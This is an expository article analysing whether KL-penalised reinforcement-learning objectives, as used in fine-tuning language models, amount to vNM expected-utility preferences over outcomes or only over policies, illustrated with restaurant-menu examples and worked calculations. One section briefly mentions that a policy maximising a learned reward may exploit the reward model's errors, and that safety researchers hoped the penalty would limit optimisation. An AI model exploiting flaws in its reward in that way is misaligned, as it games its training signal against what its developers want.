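# Whether KL penalties express preferences over outcomes or only over policies

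## Lotteries, policies and the KL penalty

A KL penalty is a term in an artificial agent's objective that penalizes the agent for behaving differently from some reference. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler, after Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler, who introduced the underlying measure in 1951. The agent still tries to earn reward, a numerical score for what happens, but the objective subtracts a penalty when the agent's action probabilities differ from the reference probabilities.

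Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty, is about what an agent ends up with and how likely each result is. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved its central theorem, usually shortened to "vNM", in 1947. Coherence arguments build on that theorem and are meant to show that an agent whose preferences break certain axioms will make choices that are worse by its own standards. Whether any of this applies to an agent with a KL penalty is disputed, because the penalty applies to how the agent chooses, while the theorem is about what the choice leads to.

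### Outcomes, lotteries and policies

In *Expected Utility Theory*, lecture slides for an MIT economics course, Wolitzky imagines a restaurant that sells only probability distributions over steak and chicken. Suppose the menu has two items. Item A gives steak with probability 0.8, item B gives steak with probability 0.2, and both give chicken otherwise.

The meal that arrives is the outcome. Each menu item is a lottery, meaning a probability distribution over outcomes. A policy is a rule that gives a probability distribution over actions for each situation the agent might be in. For example, a diner's policy might be to order A nine times in ten on weekdays and always order B at weekends. If there is only one situation, the policy is a single distribution over A and B. The base policy, π0, is a fixed reference, and the agent is penalized for departing from it. Here it can be the diner's old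 habit of ordering A and B equally often.

A policy and a menu together determine a lottery over outcomes. A diner who follows the habit gets steak with probability 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. One who switches to ordering A nine times in ten gets steak with probability 0.74.

In this example, the outcome is only the meal. If the outcome also included the order, there would be four outcomes (ordered A and got steak, ordered A and got chicken, and so on) instead of two. This choice matters because, as MIT OpenCourseWare's *Decision Making under Risk* points out, writing options as lotteries already assumes that the decision maker cares only about the consequences and can work out their probabilities when one gamble leads to another. The theorem doesn't restrict which facts count as consequences, so the modeller has to decide.

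### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The notation p ≽ q means that the agent likes lottery p at least as much as lottery q, p ≻ q means that it likes p strictly more, and p ∼ q means that it is indifferent. The mixture ap + (1−a)r is the lottery that plays p with probability a and r with probability 1−a. The theorem has four axioms.

- Completeness: the agent can compare any two lotteries. For all p and q, either p ≽ q or q ≽ p.
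- Transitivity: the comparisons never run in a circle. If p ≽ q and q ≽ r, then p ≽ r.
- Continuity: no lottery is so good or so bad that a tiny chance of it outweighs everything else. If p ≻ q ≻ r, there are numbers a and b strictly between 0 and 1 such that ap + (1−a)r ≻ q ≻ bp + (1−b)r.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, never changes which one the agent prefers. For any r and any a above 0 and up to 1, p ≽ q exactly when ap + (1−a)r ≽ aq + (1−a)r.

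Most of the argument over KL penalties depends on the independence axiom. Wolitzky describes a diner who violates it by always picking the menu item whose chance of steak is closest to one half. The diner's ranking of lotteries is complete and transitive. Let p be an even chance of steak or chicken, q chicken for certain and r steak for certain. The diner prefers p to q. If each is mixed with r by a fair coin flip, the mixture with p gives steak with probability 3/4 and the mixture with q gives it with probability 1/2. The diner now prefers the mixture with q, so mixing both lotteries with r has reversed the preference.

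The diner's preference also reverses over time. Before the coin toss, the diner wants to get q if the coin lands heads, but once it has landed heads, the diner would rather have p. MIT OpenCourseWare describes independence as an axiom of dynamic consistency, since a decision maker who satisfies it does not change their mind after the toss. Coherence arguments for independence start from changes of mind like this one.

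The theorem itself is an equivalence. Preferences over lotteries satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a function u, assigning a number to each outcome, such that the agent prefers whichever lottery has the higher expected value of u. The interesting direction is from the axioms to u, and with finitely many outcomes the proof is short:

1. The axioms guarantee a best outcome and a worst one. (If the agent is indifferent between those two, it is indifferent between everything, and u can be zero throughout.)
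2. By continuity, every lottery p is exactly as good as some gamble between the best outcome and the worst. Let U(p) be the probability of the best outcome in that gamble.
3. By independence, the agent is indifferent if, inside any mixture, the equivalent gambles replace p and q. So the mixture ap + (1−a)q is as good as a gamble that yields the best outcome with probability aU(p) + (1−a)U(q).

The third step gives U(ap + (1−a)q) = aU(p) + (1−a)U(q). The value of a mixture is therefore the weighted average of the values of its parts, which is what it means for preferences to be linear in probabilities. On a diagram of all lotteries over three outcomes, the lines joining equally good lotteries are straight and parallel.

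The function u is unique only up to scale and shift. Multiplying it by a positive number or adding a constant doesn't change the agent's choices, but any other transformation can. If chicken has utility 0, pork 0.25 and steak 1, the agent prefers a 40% chance of steak (with chicken otherwise) to certain pork, since 0.4 is more than 0.25. Taking the square root of all three utilities raises pork to 0.5 and leaves the other two unchanged, so the agent now prefers the pork.

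The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* describes two ways to relate utilities and preferences. One can start from utilities and derive what the agent should prefer, or start from preferences and derive the utilities. For an agent with a KL penalty, the formula comes first because a designer wrote it. It is still an open question what kind of preferences the formula represents and what those preferences are over.

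### KL divergence and the penalised objective

The KL divergence of a distribution p from a distribution q is the average, under p, of the logarithm of the ratio between them:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) · log( p(x) / q(x) )

It is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

In the diner example, the base policy gives A and B probability 0.5 each, and the new policy gives A probability 0.9. The divergence of the new policy from the base policy is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5), which is 0.529 − 0.161, or about 0.37 nats. Swapping the two policies gives 0.51 nats, so the order of the arguments matters and KL divergence isn't a distance in the ordinary sense.

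The KL divergence is also much larger when a policy shifts probability to actions the base policy rarely takes. Raising an action's probability from one half to certainty produces a divergence of 0.69 nats. Raising another action's probability from one in a million to one half moves about the same amount of probability but produces a divergence of 6.2 nats. If the base policy gives an action zero probability, any chance of taking it makes the divergence infinite.

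The penalised objective subtracts this divergence from the expected reward. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, write it in the form that has become standard:

J(π) = E[r] − β · KL(π‖π0)

Here E[r] is the reward the agent can expect under policy π, and β, the penalty weight, is a positive number that sets how much reward one nat of divergence costs. The policy that maximises J has a simple form:

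π*(a) ∝ π0(a) · exp( r(a) / β )

The sign ∝ means "proportional to": compute the right-hand side for every action, then rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. If chance intervenes between the action and the reward, as it does in the restaurant, r(a) is the average reward that action a brings. This is the tilted policy, so called because it takes the base policy and tilts it towards actions with higher reward. (The derivation belongs with the case of the language model.)

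Give the diner a reward of 1 for steak and 0 for chicken, and set β to 0.5. Four policies then score as follows.

| Policy | Probability of ordering A | Probability of steak (= expected reward) | KL from base policy, in nats | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.500 |
| Tilted policy | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.15 | 0.585 |
| A nine times in ten | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.37 | 0.556 |
| Always A | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.453 |

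Of the four policies, always ordering A yields the most steak but has the lowest J, lower even than the old habit. An agent that maximises J orders A more often than the old habit did, but not always, and how often depends on β. The tilted policy orders A more than 99% of the time at β = 0.1 and only 53% of the time at β = 5.

Once the designer has picked β, the scale of the rewards also matters in J, unlike in a vNM utility function. Doubling every reward has the same effect on the tilted policy as halving β. Adding a constant to every reward leaves the policy unchanged.

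### Where designers use the penalty, and why

The best-known use of the KL penalty is in fine-tuning language models, when developers take a model that has learned to predict text and train it further to produce text that people rate highly. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, did this with a version of GPT-2. They trained a second model, called a reward model, to predict which of several continuations a person would pick, and then trained the language model to produce text that scored well on it. The base policy was the language model before this training. They subtracted from each response's score β times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the new policy to its probability under the base policy. The average of the amount subtracted is the KL penalty.

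Ziegler and colleagues list several purposes for the KL penalty. It keeps the model's outputs varied and close to the kind of text on which the reward model's scores are meaningful. In their style tasks, it was also part of the task definition, because the human labellers judged only style and the penalty had to keep the text coherent and on topic. When they used a sentiment classifier as the reward, they expected training without the penalty to produce incoherent text. They found that runs with the same β could end at quite different KL divergences, so in some experiments they adjusted β during training to hold the divergence near a target.

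The second purpose is now the usual one. A reward model only approximates what people want, and a policy that maximises the learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). The KL penalty is common but no longer universal. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites the teams behind the GLM-4.5 and Olmo language models among those who have left it out.

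The idea is older in control research. *Information Asymmetry in KL-Regularized RL* (Galashov, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2019) traces it to work by Todorov, Kappen and others from 2007 onwards. The paper's agents act over many steps and incur a KL penalty at each one, measured against a "default policy" that captures behaviour useful for many goals. For a simulated humanoid, that behaviour is mostly walking, wherever it is going. If the default policy picks all actions with equal probability, the penalty reduces, up to a constant, to a bonus for acting unpredictably.

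Safety researchers have hoped for a stronger effect, that the penalty would limit how hard an agent optimises. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) explain why in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*. Very successful maximisation of a slightly wrong reward may be disastrous, but if a trusted policy would almost never bring about some terrible result, and the agent is heavily penalised for making rare things common, then the result should stay rare. They also note that Gao and co-workers used total KL divergence from the base policy to measure how much optimisation had taken place. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) groups the penalty with other proposals for the same problem, such as quantilizers, agents that choose at random among the better actions of a base policy instead of taking the single best. However, Cohen and colleagues doubt that the penalty would provide this protection when the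 base policy only imitates a trusted one.

### Three questions about J

The question of whether a KL penalty expresses preferences over outcomes or only over policies combines three questions that can have different answers.

1. Does J depend only on the outcome lottery? If two policies lead to the same lottery, do they always get the same J?
2. Is J linear in that lottery, so that maximising J amounts to maximising the expectation of some utility function over outcomes?
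3. Do coherence arguments apply to an agent that maximises J, and can they fault it?

*On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams et al., 2023) treats an objective as a ranking of policies and compares 17 ways of specifying one. The loosest kind specifies the ranking directly and allows any ranking. The next kind assigns a number to each policy, and the numbers can be anything. A stricter kind assigns a number to the lottery over trajectories that the policy produces, where a trajectory is the full sequence of states and actions in one run. A still stricter kind scores each trajectory and takes the average, so the objective is linear in the trajectory probabilities. Because trajectories include actions, this scheme counts actions as part of the outcome. An answer that holds for trajectories may therefore fail for someone who cares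 only about the end result.

The diner who wants the chance of steak near one half has a ranking that depends only on the outcome lottery but isn't linear, so the first two questions can have different answers. Linearity here is a property of the ranking, not of the formula used to express it. For example, the cube of an expected utility is a curved function of the probabilities, yet it orders lotteries exactly as the expected utility does. The per-response form of the penalty makes the second question harder to settle at a glance, because it lets a designer write J as the average of a single modified reward, which looks like an ordinary expected utility. Whether it is one depends on what may go into a utility function.

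Judging whether the agent is coherent also requires a standard by which it can do worse. The best-known coherence argument is the money pump, a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it with a sure loss. For an agent with a KL penalty, the loss could be in expected reward or in J, and a series of choices that lowers expected reward need not lower J.

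## A choice between two equally good outcomes

Suppose the restaurant now serves the diner whichever dish they order, steak or chicken, so each action leads to its own outcome. Ordering steak 30% of the time is then a lottery that gives steak with probability 0.3. Because the policy and the outcome lottery are the same, J depends only on the outcome lottery, whether or not the order counts as part of the outcome. The remaining question is whether J is linear in that lottery.

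### Equal rewards

Suppose both dishes have reward 0, the diner's old habit is to order each half the time, and β is 1. Expected reward is 0 whatever the diner does, so J equals minus the KL divergence. Always ordering steak has a divergence of log(1/0.5), or 0.693 nats, so its J is −0.693. Always ordering chicken has the same J. Ordering each half the time matches the habit exactly, so its J is 0.

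These three numbers are enough to break the independence axiom:

1. Steak for certain and chicken for certain have the same J, so the diner is indifferent between them.
2. Mix each of them with chicken by a fair coin flip. Steak becomes the even mixture. Chicken mixed with chicken is still chicken for certain.
3. Independence requires the diner to be indifferent between these two results as well.
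4. The even mixture has a J of 0 and chicken for certain has −0.693, so the diner strictly prefers the even mixture.

The argument doesn't depend on the tie. If steak's reward rises to 0.1, steak for certain has a J of −0.593, and the diner strictly prefers it to chicken for certain, at −0.693. Suppose a fair coin flip then mixes each option with steak. Steak stays at −0.593, but chicken becomes the even mixture, with a J of 0.05, so the diner now prefers the option that includes chicken.

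Replacing J with another formula that ranks lotteries in the same order wouldn't give an expected utility either. As the probability of steak goes from 0 to 1, an expected utility only rises, only falls or stays level. With equal rewards, J rises until the probability reaches one half and then falls. Any such replacement would do the same. J ranks lotteries by how close the chance of steak is to one half, as the diner in Wolitzky's slides does.

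Economists have tried weaker axioms in place of independence. *On The Independence Axiom*, which argues for dropping the axiom, lists several, including betweenness, which requires only that a mixture of two equally good lotteries be as good as they are. J violates betweenness too, because it ranks the even mixture above either outcome alone. J's preferences are what economists call convex, which *Deliberately Stochastic* (2018) describes as an affinity for randomising between equally good options. Designers often want this behaviour. *Policy Optimization Reinforcement Learning with Entropy Regularization* (2019) counts it as an advantage that an agent with an entropy bonus divides its probability equally among equally attractive actions, whereas a standard agent would settle on one of them at random.

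A KL penalty with a uniform base policy is an entropy bonus minus a constant, so the same problem appears in the literature on entropy bonuses. Pitis (2026) points out in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* that, under the independence axiom, the value of a random choice equals the probability-weighted average of the values of its actions. An entropy bonus raises the value above that average, so it violates independence wherever the agent randomises. In the example, the average is −0.693, but the even mixture has a J of 0.

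Pitis responds by requiring independence only for lotteries that the world imposes on the agent, and he applies other conditions to the agent's own randomising. All the randomness in this example is the diner's own, so the example no longer violates the axiom. But anyone who accepts this restriction also accepts that J values a mixture differently depending on whether the randomness comes from the world or the agent, which is hard to describe as a preference over outcome lotteries alone.

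### An outcome the base policy never picks

If the menu also has fish, which the diner has never ordered, π0 gives steak and chicken probability 0.5 each and fish 0. Any policy that gives fish a positive probability then has an infinite KL divergence from π0, so its J is minus infinity.

This breaks continuity, the axiom that rules out a lottery so bad that a tiny chance of it outweighs everything else. The diner prefers the even mixture of steak and chicken (J = 0) to steak for certain (−0.693), and steak for certain to fish for certain (minus infinity). Continuity requires that some gamble between the even mixture and fish, with a positive chance of fish, still be better than steak for certain. But even a one-in-a-billion chance of fish sends J to minus infinity, so no such gamble exists, even if fish has a reward of a million. The diner is also indifferent between a one-in-a-billion chance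 of fish and fish for certain, because both have the same J.

The problem disappears as soon as fish has any positive base probability. If the habit includes fish one time in a million, with the rest split evenly between steak and chicken, a lottery with a 1% chance of fish and equal chances of steak and chicken has a J of about −0.08. The diner would choose it over a guaranteed steak. Papers on KL penalties often avoid the problem by assuming positive base probabilities. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, assumes that its base model gives every possible text a positive probability. This assumption doesn't restore independence, which failed above even though the base policy gave both dishes probability one half.

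### Splitting the penalty

The logarithm of a ratio is a difference of logarithms, so the penalty comes apart into two terms:

−β · KL(p‖π0) = β · E[log π0] + β · H(p)

Here p is the lottery, and H(p) = −Σ p(x) · log p(x) is its entropy, a measure of how spread out it is. Entropy is 0 when one outcome is certain and 0.693 for an even split between two. Adding the expected reward and grouping the terms gives

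J = E[ r + β · log π0 ] + β · H(p)

The expression in square brackets assigns each outcome a number, u(x) = r(x) + β · log π0(x). For fixed rewards, base policy and β, u(x) doesn't depend on the lottery, so its expectation is linear in the lottery's probabilities. As long as π0 is positive everywhere, u is an ordinary vNM utility function over outcomes. It is higher for outcomes with more reward and for outcomes that are more likely under the base policy.

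An agent that maximised only the expectation of u would always pick the outcome with the highest u, barring ties. Suppose the habit is to order steak nine times in ten, chicken has reward 1, steak has reward 0, and β is 1. Then u is −0.105 for steak and −1.303 for chicken, so this agent always orders steak, even though chicken has the higher reward. If chicken's reward rose above log 9, or about 2.2, the agent would always order chicken. An agent that maximises all of J orders chicken 23% of the time when chicken's reward is 1. That share rises smoothly with the reward and reaches one half at about 2.2.

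*Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019), which trains conversational models with a KL penalty, makes the same split between a term that rewards actions likely under the pre-trained model and one analogous to an entropy bonus. *Sequence Tutor* (2016) compares two ways of accounting for the base policy when training models that generate sequences. In one, the learned value function includes the log-probability under the base policy, as u does. In the other, the value function leaves it out, so the algorithm has to bring the base policy back in when it chooses an action.

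Only the entropy term cannot be read as a vNM expected utility. It is also an average, of −log p(x), but the number it assigns to an outcome depends on the lottery. Steak gets 0 in the lottery where it is certain and 0.693 in the even mixture, while a vNM utility function must give it the same number in both. No other formula can remove this problem, because, as *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) notes, the vNM theorem implies that no objective is equivalent to both an expected utility and a non-expected utility. Continuity failed in the fish example for a different reason, a defect in u, since log π0(fish) is minus infinity.

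In economics, *Stochastic Choice and Revealed Perturbed Utility* (Fudenberg, Iijima and Strzalecki, 2015) studies perturbed utility, the sum of an expected utility and a nonlinear function of the choice probabilities. J is a perturbed utility with u as the utility and β times the entropy as the perturbation. In reinforcement learning, Subramani and colleagues call the corresponding class regularised RL. They prove that it can express tasks that several other formalisms cannot. One of those formalisms is reward machines, which let the reward depend on a simple memory of what has happened so far.

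### Unequal rewards and their scale

Return to the even habit and β = 1, and give steak a reward of 1 and chicken a reward of 0. The tilted policy weights steak by e and chicken by 1, so it orders steak with probability e/(e+1), or 0.731, and chicken with probability 0.269. As steak becomes more likely, expected u rises all the way, while entropy rises only until the probability reaches one half and then falls:

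| Probability of steak | Expected u | Entropy | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.693 | 0 | −0.693 |
| 0.5 | −0.193 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 0.731 | 0.038 | 0.582 | 0.620 |
| 0.9 | 0.207 | 0.325 | 0.532 |
| 1 | 0.307 | 0 | 0.307 |

The diner gets more reward from steak, yet prefers a 27% chance of not getting it (valued at 0.620) to having it for certain (0.307). No expected utility maximiser could have that preference, because the expected utility of a mixture of outcomes can't exceed the utility of the best one.

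The result also depends on the scale of the rewards, as it did in the restaurant example in the opening section. Doubling the rewards to 2 and 0 raises the tilted policy's probability of steak from 0.731 to 0.881. It also changes how the diner ranks other lotteries. With rewards of 1 and 0, the diner prefers the even mixture (J = 0.500) to steak for certain (J = 0.307). With rewards of 2 and 0, the diner prefers steak for certain (J = 1.307) to the even mixture (J = 1.000). If (1, 0) and (2, 0) were vNM utility functions, they would represent the same preferences, and the doubling would not change the diner's choices.

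Doubling β along with the rewards would restore the original ranking. Pitis observes that no set of axioms determines the penalty weight, and that a claim about the right weight is meaningless until someone fixes the scale of the rewards. In practice, according to *Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), designers who use an entropy bonus have to tune the reward scale for each environment, and a poor choice can badly damage performance.

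The tilted policy does satisfy a different condition with a similar name, the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires the ratio between the probabilities of two actions to stay the same when other actions become available. The diner orders steak about 2.72 times as often as chicken. If fish becomes available with reward 0, and the base policy gives each dish a third, the probabilities of steak, chicken and fish are 0.576, 0.212 and 0.212, so steak is still about 2.72 times as likely as chicken. The vNM independence axiom is about mixing lotteries, so an agent can satisfy the first condition and violate the axiom, as this diner does.

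### Machina's local utility

An agent without a vNM utility function can still behave like an expected utility maximiser when the options differ only slightly. Machina (1982), in *Expected Utility Analysis without the Independence Axiom*, showed that the basic tools of expected utility theory survive without independence if preferences are smooth in the probabilities. His argument is the one that lets a straight line approximate a curve. Let V be the agent's score for lotteries and p the lottery it holds now. For any nearby lottery q,

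V(q) − V(p) ≈ Σ [ q(x) − p(x) ] · U(x; p)

The right-hand side is a difference in expected utility, with U(x; p) as the utility of outcome x. Machina calls U the local utility function at p. The agent ranks small changes from p the way an expected utility maximiser with utility U would. The local utility function generally differs between lotteries, and Bardsley (1993) stresses in *Local utility functions* that it isn't a guide to large changes in risk. A vNM agent is the special case in which U is the same at every lottery.

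For J, the local utility comes from differentiating with respect to the probability of each outcome. Up to a constant that affects no comparison, it is

U(x; p) = r(x) − β · log( p(x) / π0(x) )

This is the reward minus a charge for how much more likely the outcome is under p than under the base policy. With rewards of 1 and 0, it takes these values:

| Current probability of steak | Local utility of steak | Local utility of chicken |
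|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (the habit) | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| 0.731 (tilted policy) | 0.620 | 0.620 |
| 0.9 | 0.412 | 1.609 |
| 1 | 0.307 | infinite |

At the diner's habit, the local utility is just the reward, so the first small step is the one a pure reward maximiser would take. At 0.9 the order has reversed, and the diner prefers to shift some probability back to chicken.

At the tilted policy the two values are equal, and they have to be. If steak had the higher local utility, moving a little probability from chicken to steak would raise J, so the diner wouldn't yet be at the maximum. The formula gives the same answer. Write the tilted policy as π0(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z, with Z as the rescaling factor. Substituting it into U cancels the reward and leaves β · log Z for every outcome. Here Z is 1.859 and its logarithm is 0.620, which is also the value of J at the tilted policy. (The same flat function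 returns when the penalty is read as insurance against a wrong reward.)

A vNM agent with a flat utility function would be indifferent between all lotteries. The diner isn't, because only the straight-line approximation to J at the tilted policy is flat, while J itself curves downwards on both sides. Raising the probability of steak from 0.731 by one percentage point lowers J by 0.00026. Raising it by ten points lowers J by 0.028, more than a hundred times as much.

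Local utilities also explain why the preferences depend on the scale of the reward. Machina (1985) states in *Generalized Expected Utility Analysis and the Nature of Observed Violations* that local utilities, like vNM utility functions, are unique up to scale and shift. But the reward is only part of the local utility for J, so doubling the reward without doubling β changes the shape of U and therefore the preferences.

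According to the same work, an agent never prefers a dominated lottery if every local utility function ranks the outcomes in the usual order, from worst to best. A lottery is dominated if another lottery can be made from it by moving probability to better outcomes. If "better" means higher reward, J fails this condition because the order reverses at 0.9, and the diner does prefer the tilted policy to steak for certain. Machina describes a preference for dominated lotteries as making book against oneself. That criticism applies to the diner only if reward is the right measure of what is better for them.

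J is not smooth where some outcome has probability zero. If steak is certain, the local utility of chicken is infinite, so moving a small enough probability to chicken always raises J, however large the reward for steak. The tilted policy therefore gives positive probability to every outcome that the base policy allows.

Machina developed his theory to describe people, and people tend to violate independence in the opposite direction. In Allais's example, the subject first chooses between a million dollars for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of five million, an 89% chance of one million and a 1% chance of nothing. The subject then chooses between an 11% chance of one million and a 10% chance of five million, each paying nothing otherwise. Machina reports that people most commonly choose the certain million and then the 10% chance of five million. These choices violate independence,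 which requires anyone who prefers the certain million to prefer the 11% chance as well.

An agent that maximises J over these three outcomes can't give the common answers. The difference in expected u between the certain million and the gamble equals the difference between the 11% chance and the 10% chance. The entropy term lowers J for the certain million by 0.38β relative to the gamble, and raises J for the 11% chance by 0.02β relative to the 10% chance. So the agent can violate independence only by turning down the certain million and taking the 11% chance of one million. The entropy term penalises the certainty that Allais's subjects give up some expected money to have.

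## Two actions that lead to the same outcome

In the last example there was only one way to order each dish, so the policy and the outcome lottery were the same list of probabilities. Suppose the restaurant now lists the same steak twice, as a main course and as the daily special. The diner can order the main (action a1), the special (a2) or chicken (a3). Both steak orders bring the same plate at the same price, and only the meal counts as the outcome. The diner's habit, π0, is to order the main half the time, the special a quarter of the time and chicken a quarter of the time.

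The habit gives steak with probability 0.75. Many other policies do too, because the diner can split the steak orders between the main and the special in any proportion. With β = 1 and a reward of 1 for steak and 0 for chicken, three of these policies score as follows.

| Main, special, chicken | Probability of steak | KL from the habit | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 (the habit) | 0.75 | 0 | 0.750 |
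| 0.75, 0, 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.304 | 0.446 |
| 0, 0.75, 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.824 | −0.074 |

The divergence in the second row is 0.75 × log(0.75/0.5). Chicken adds nothing because its probability hasn't changed, and the special adds nothing because its probability is now zero.

So J doesn't depend only on the outcome lottery. It gives the same lottery a range of values and therefore doesn't rank lotteries. This is a deeper failure than breaking independence, which is a condition on such rankings. Wolitzky's diner breaks independence but still ranks lotteries.

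The same problem arises when comparing different lotteries. A policy that orders the main 40% of the time, the special 20% and chicken 40% gives steak with probability 0.6 and has a J of 0.546. That is worse than the first row of the table and better than the second, so whether the diner prefers a 75% chance of steak to a 60% chance depends on how they would order the steak.

### Dividing the divergence by outcome

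The extra cost in the second and third rows comes entirely from changing the mix of steak orders. A standard identity, the chain rule for KL divergence, separates this cost from the cost of changing the lottery. Let p be the outcome lottery under π, and p0 the one under π0. Let π(a|x) be the probability that the agent took action a, given that the outcome was x. If every action leads to one outcome for certain, π(a) = p(x) · π(a|x), and the same holds for π0. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and averaging under π gives

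KL(π‖π0) = KL(p‖p0) + Σ p(x) · KL( π(·|x) ‖ π0(·|x) )

The first term on the right compares the two lotteries. The second is the average, over outcomes, of how much the agent has changed its way of reaching each one. In the second row of the table, the first term is zero. When steak arrives, the agent has ordered it as the main two times in three under the habit and every time under the new policy, a divergence of log(1/0.667) = 0.405. Steak arrives 75% of the time, so it contributes 0.75 × 0.405 = 0.304 to the average.

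If the reward depends only on the meal, the diner gains nothing from the second term. Restoring the old mix of steak orders raises J without changing the chance of steak. The tilted policy keeps the old mix because it multiplies the probabilities of the main and the special by the same factor, exp(1/β). With β = 1, it orders the main with probability 0.594, the special with 0.297 and chicken with 0.109, so the main is still twice as likely as the special.

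The chance of steak is then 0.891. If the penalty applied only to meals, it would compare the diner's chance of steak with the habitual 0.75, and the best policy would give a chance of 0.75e/(0.75e + 0.25), which is also 0.891. A diner who has fully optimised J therefore ends up with the same lottery as under a penalty on outcomes. We can also use J to rank lotteries by giving each lottery the J of the best policy that produces it, although this ranking violates independence as before.

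Song and Zhu (2026), in *Potential emergence in LLM agents*, rely on this step to describe language models that choose the next stage of a task. Many texts can express the same choice, so Song and Zhu group texts by choice, apply the chain rule, and drop the second term, arguing that rewording a choice doesn't change its reward. They trained the model Qwen3.5-9B on two small tasks, picking the next of eight safety tests and the next of twelve checkpoints in a physics problem. The tilted formula, applied to the choice probabilities before training, predicted how each probability would change, with correlations of 0.76 and 0.89 between prediction and measurement.

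Training moved the model less than the ideal formula predicts, so Song and Zhu fitted one scale factor per task to correct the prediction, which made the effective β about three times the nominal one. They attribute the gap to training that stopped short of the optimum. With larger penalties on the first task, the factor was close to 1. Song and Zhu counted choices, so their results support the predicted lottery over choices but don't directly test whether the mix of wordings stayed the same.

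The equivalence can fail for a model partway through training, since the model may not have the best policy for the lottery it produces. It also doesn't make J a preference over meals when the menu changes. If the restaurant drops the main and keeps the special, every lottery over steak and chicken remains available, so a diner who cared only about the chances of each meal would still order steak 89% of the time. The diner who maximises J, with the same habit as reference, now orders it 73% of the time, because the habit gave the special no more weight than chicken. This follows because the tilted policy satisfies the independence of irrelevant alternatives, so the special is 2.72 times as likely as chicken whether or not the main is on the menu.

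### When chance comes between the action and the outcome

So far each order has determined the meal. Suppose instead that the kitchen tosses a fair coin to choose between steak and chicken, whether the order is for the main or the special.

If these are the only two orders, the diner gets the same lottery whatever they do. A penalty on meals alone is then always zero and leaves the diner indifferent between all policies. J still falls whenever the diner departs from the habitual mix, so it expresses a preference only among ways of getting the same lottery. The two penalties don't yet conflict, because the habitual mix minimizes both.

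They do conflict once the diner can also order plain chicken. The habit is still 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, β is 1, and the rewards are the same. If the diner always orders the two surprises in the habitual ratio of two to one, the only remaining choice is how often to order a surprise.

| Probability of ordering a surprise | Probability of steak | KL between lotteries of meals | KL between policies | Reward minus KL of meals | J |
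|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.750 (the habit) | 0.375 | 0 | 0 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| 0.832 (tilted policy) | 0.416 | 0.004 | 0.019 | 0.412 | 0.396 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.032 | 0.288 | 0.468 | 0.212 |

If the penalty applied only to meals, the diner would always order a surprise. When it applies to policies, they order a surprise 83% of the time, and always ordering one scores worse than keeping to the habit.

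The chain rule still holds here, but the diner can no longer bring the second term to zero without giving something up. A plate of chicken may have come from a surprise or from an order of chicken. The second term is zero only if the odds of each source, given chicken, match those under the diner's habit. Ordering more surprises makes it more likely that any chicken that arrives came from a surprise, so changing the lottery also changes those odds. Keeping the ratio between the main and the special removes only part of the penalty.

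This can happen without duplicate actions. In the restaurant example from the opening section, with β = 0.5, the tilted policy ordered item A, which was more likely to bring steak, 77% of the time. With a penalty on meals alone, the diner would always order A. Each policy in that example produces a different lottery, so J depends only on the lottery, but it isn't the reward minus the divergence between lotteries.

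The divergence between lotteries is never larger than the divergence between policies, because the second term of the chain rule can't be negative. Some designers penalise changes in the states an agent visits instead of changes in its actions. The choice between these penalties matters most when a small change in policy has large effects.

### Counting the action as part of the outcome

An obvious fix is to record the order along with the meal, so that "steak, ordered as the main" and "steak, ordered as the special" become two outcomes. The two policies that gave the same lottery of meals now give different lotteries, and J can value them differently without contradiction. This also works for the surprise dishes. The kitchen's coin is the same under both policies, so the divergence between the lotteries of order-and-meal pairs equals the divergence between the policies.

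J then depends only on the outcome lottery, but it is still not linear in that lottery's probabilities. On the menu that lists steak twice, each order now has its own outcome, as on the two-dish menu, so J violates independence in the same way.

Subramani and colleagues prove both halves of this for agents that act over many steps. They compare every ordered pair of their 17 formalisms, 289 pairs in all, and determine in each case whether the first can express every ranking of policies that the second can, in any environment with finitely many states and actions. Their regularised RL scores a policy by

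J(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ ( R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) − α · F[π(sₜ)] ) ]

Here sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at step t, R is the reward for each transition, and γ is a discount factor that gives later steps less weight. F maps the agent's action probabilities in the current state to a number, and α is the weight on that number. If F is the KL divergence from a fixed base policy and α is β, the weighted term is a KL penalty.

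Their results show that a function of the lottery over trajectories can express any regularised objective, but that scoring each trajectory separately and ranking policies by their average score is not always enough. In our terms, J depends only on the lottery over trajectories and is not linear in it.

If two policies produce the same trajectory lottery, they have the same probability of reaching each state, and the same probability of reaching it and taking each action there. Dividing the second probability by the first gives the probability of the action in that state. The policies therefore agree in every state that either ever reaches, so their penalties are equal. This proof of the positive result requires trajectories to include actions. If trajectories recorded only the meals, the lottery would not determine the diner's action probabilities, and the steak listed twice would be a counterexample.

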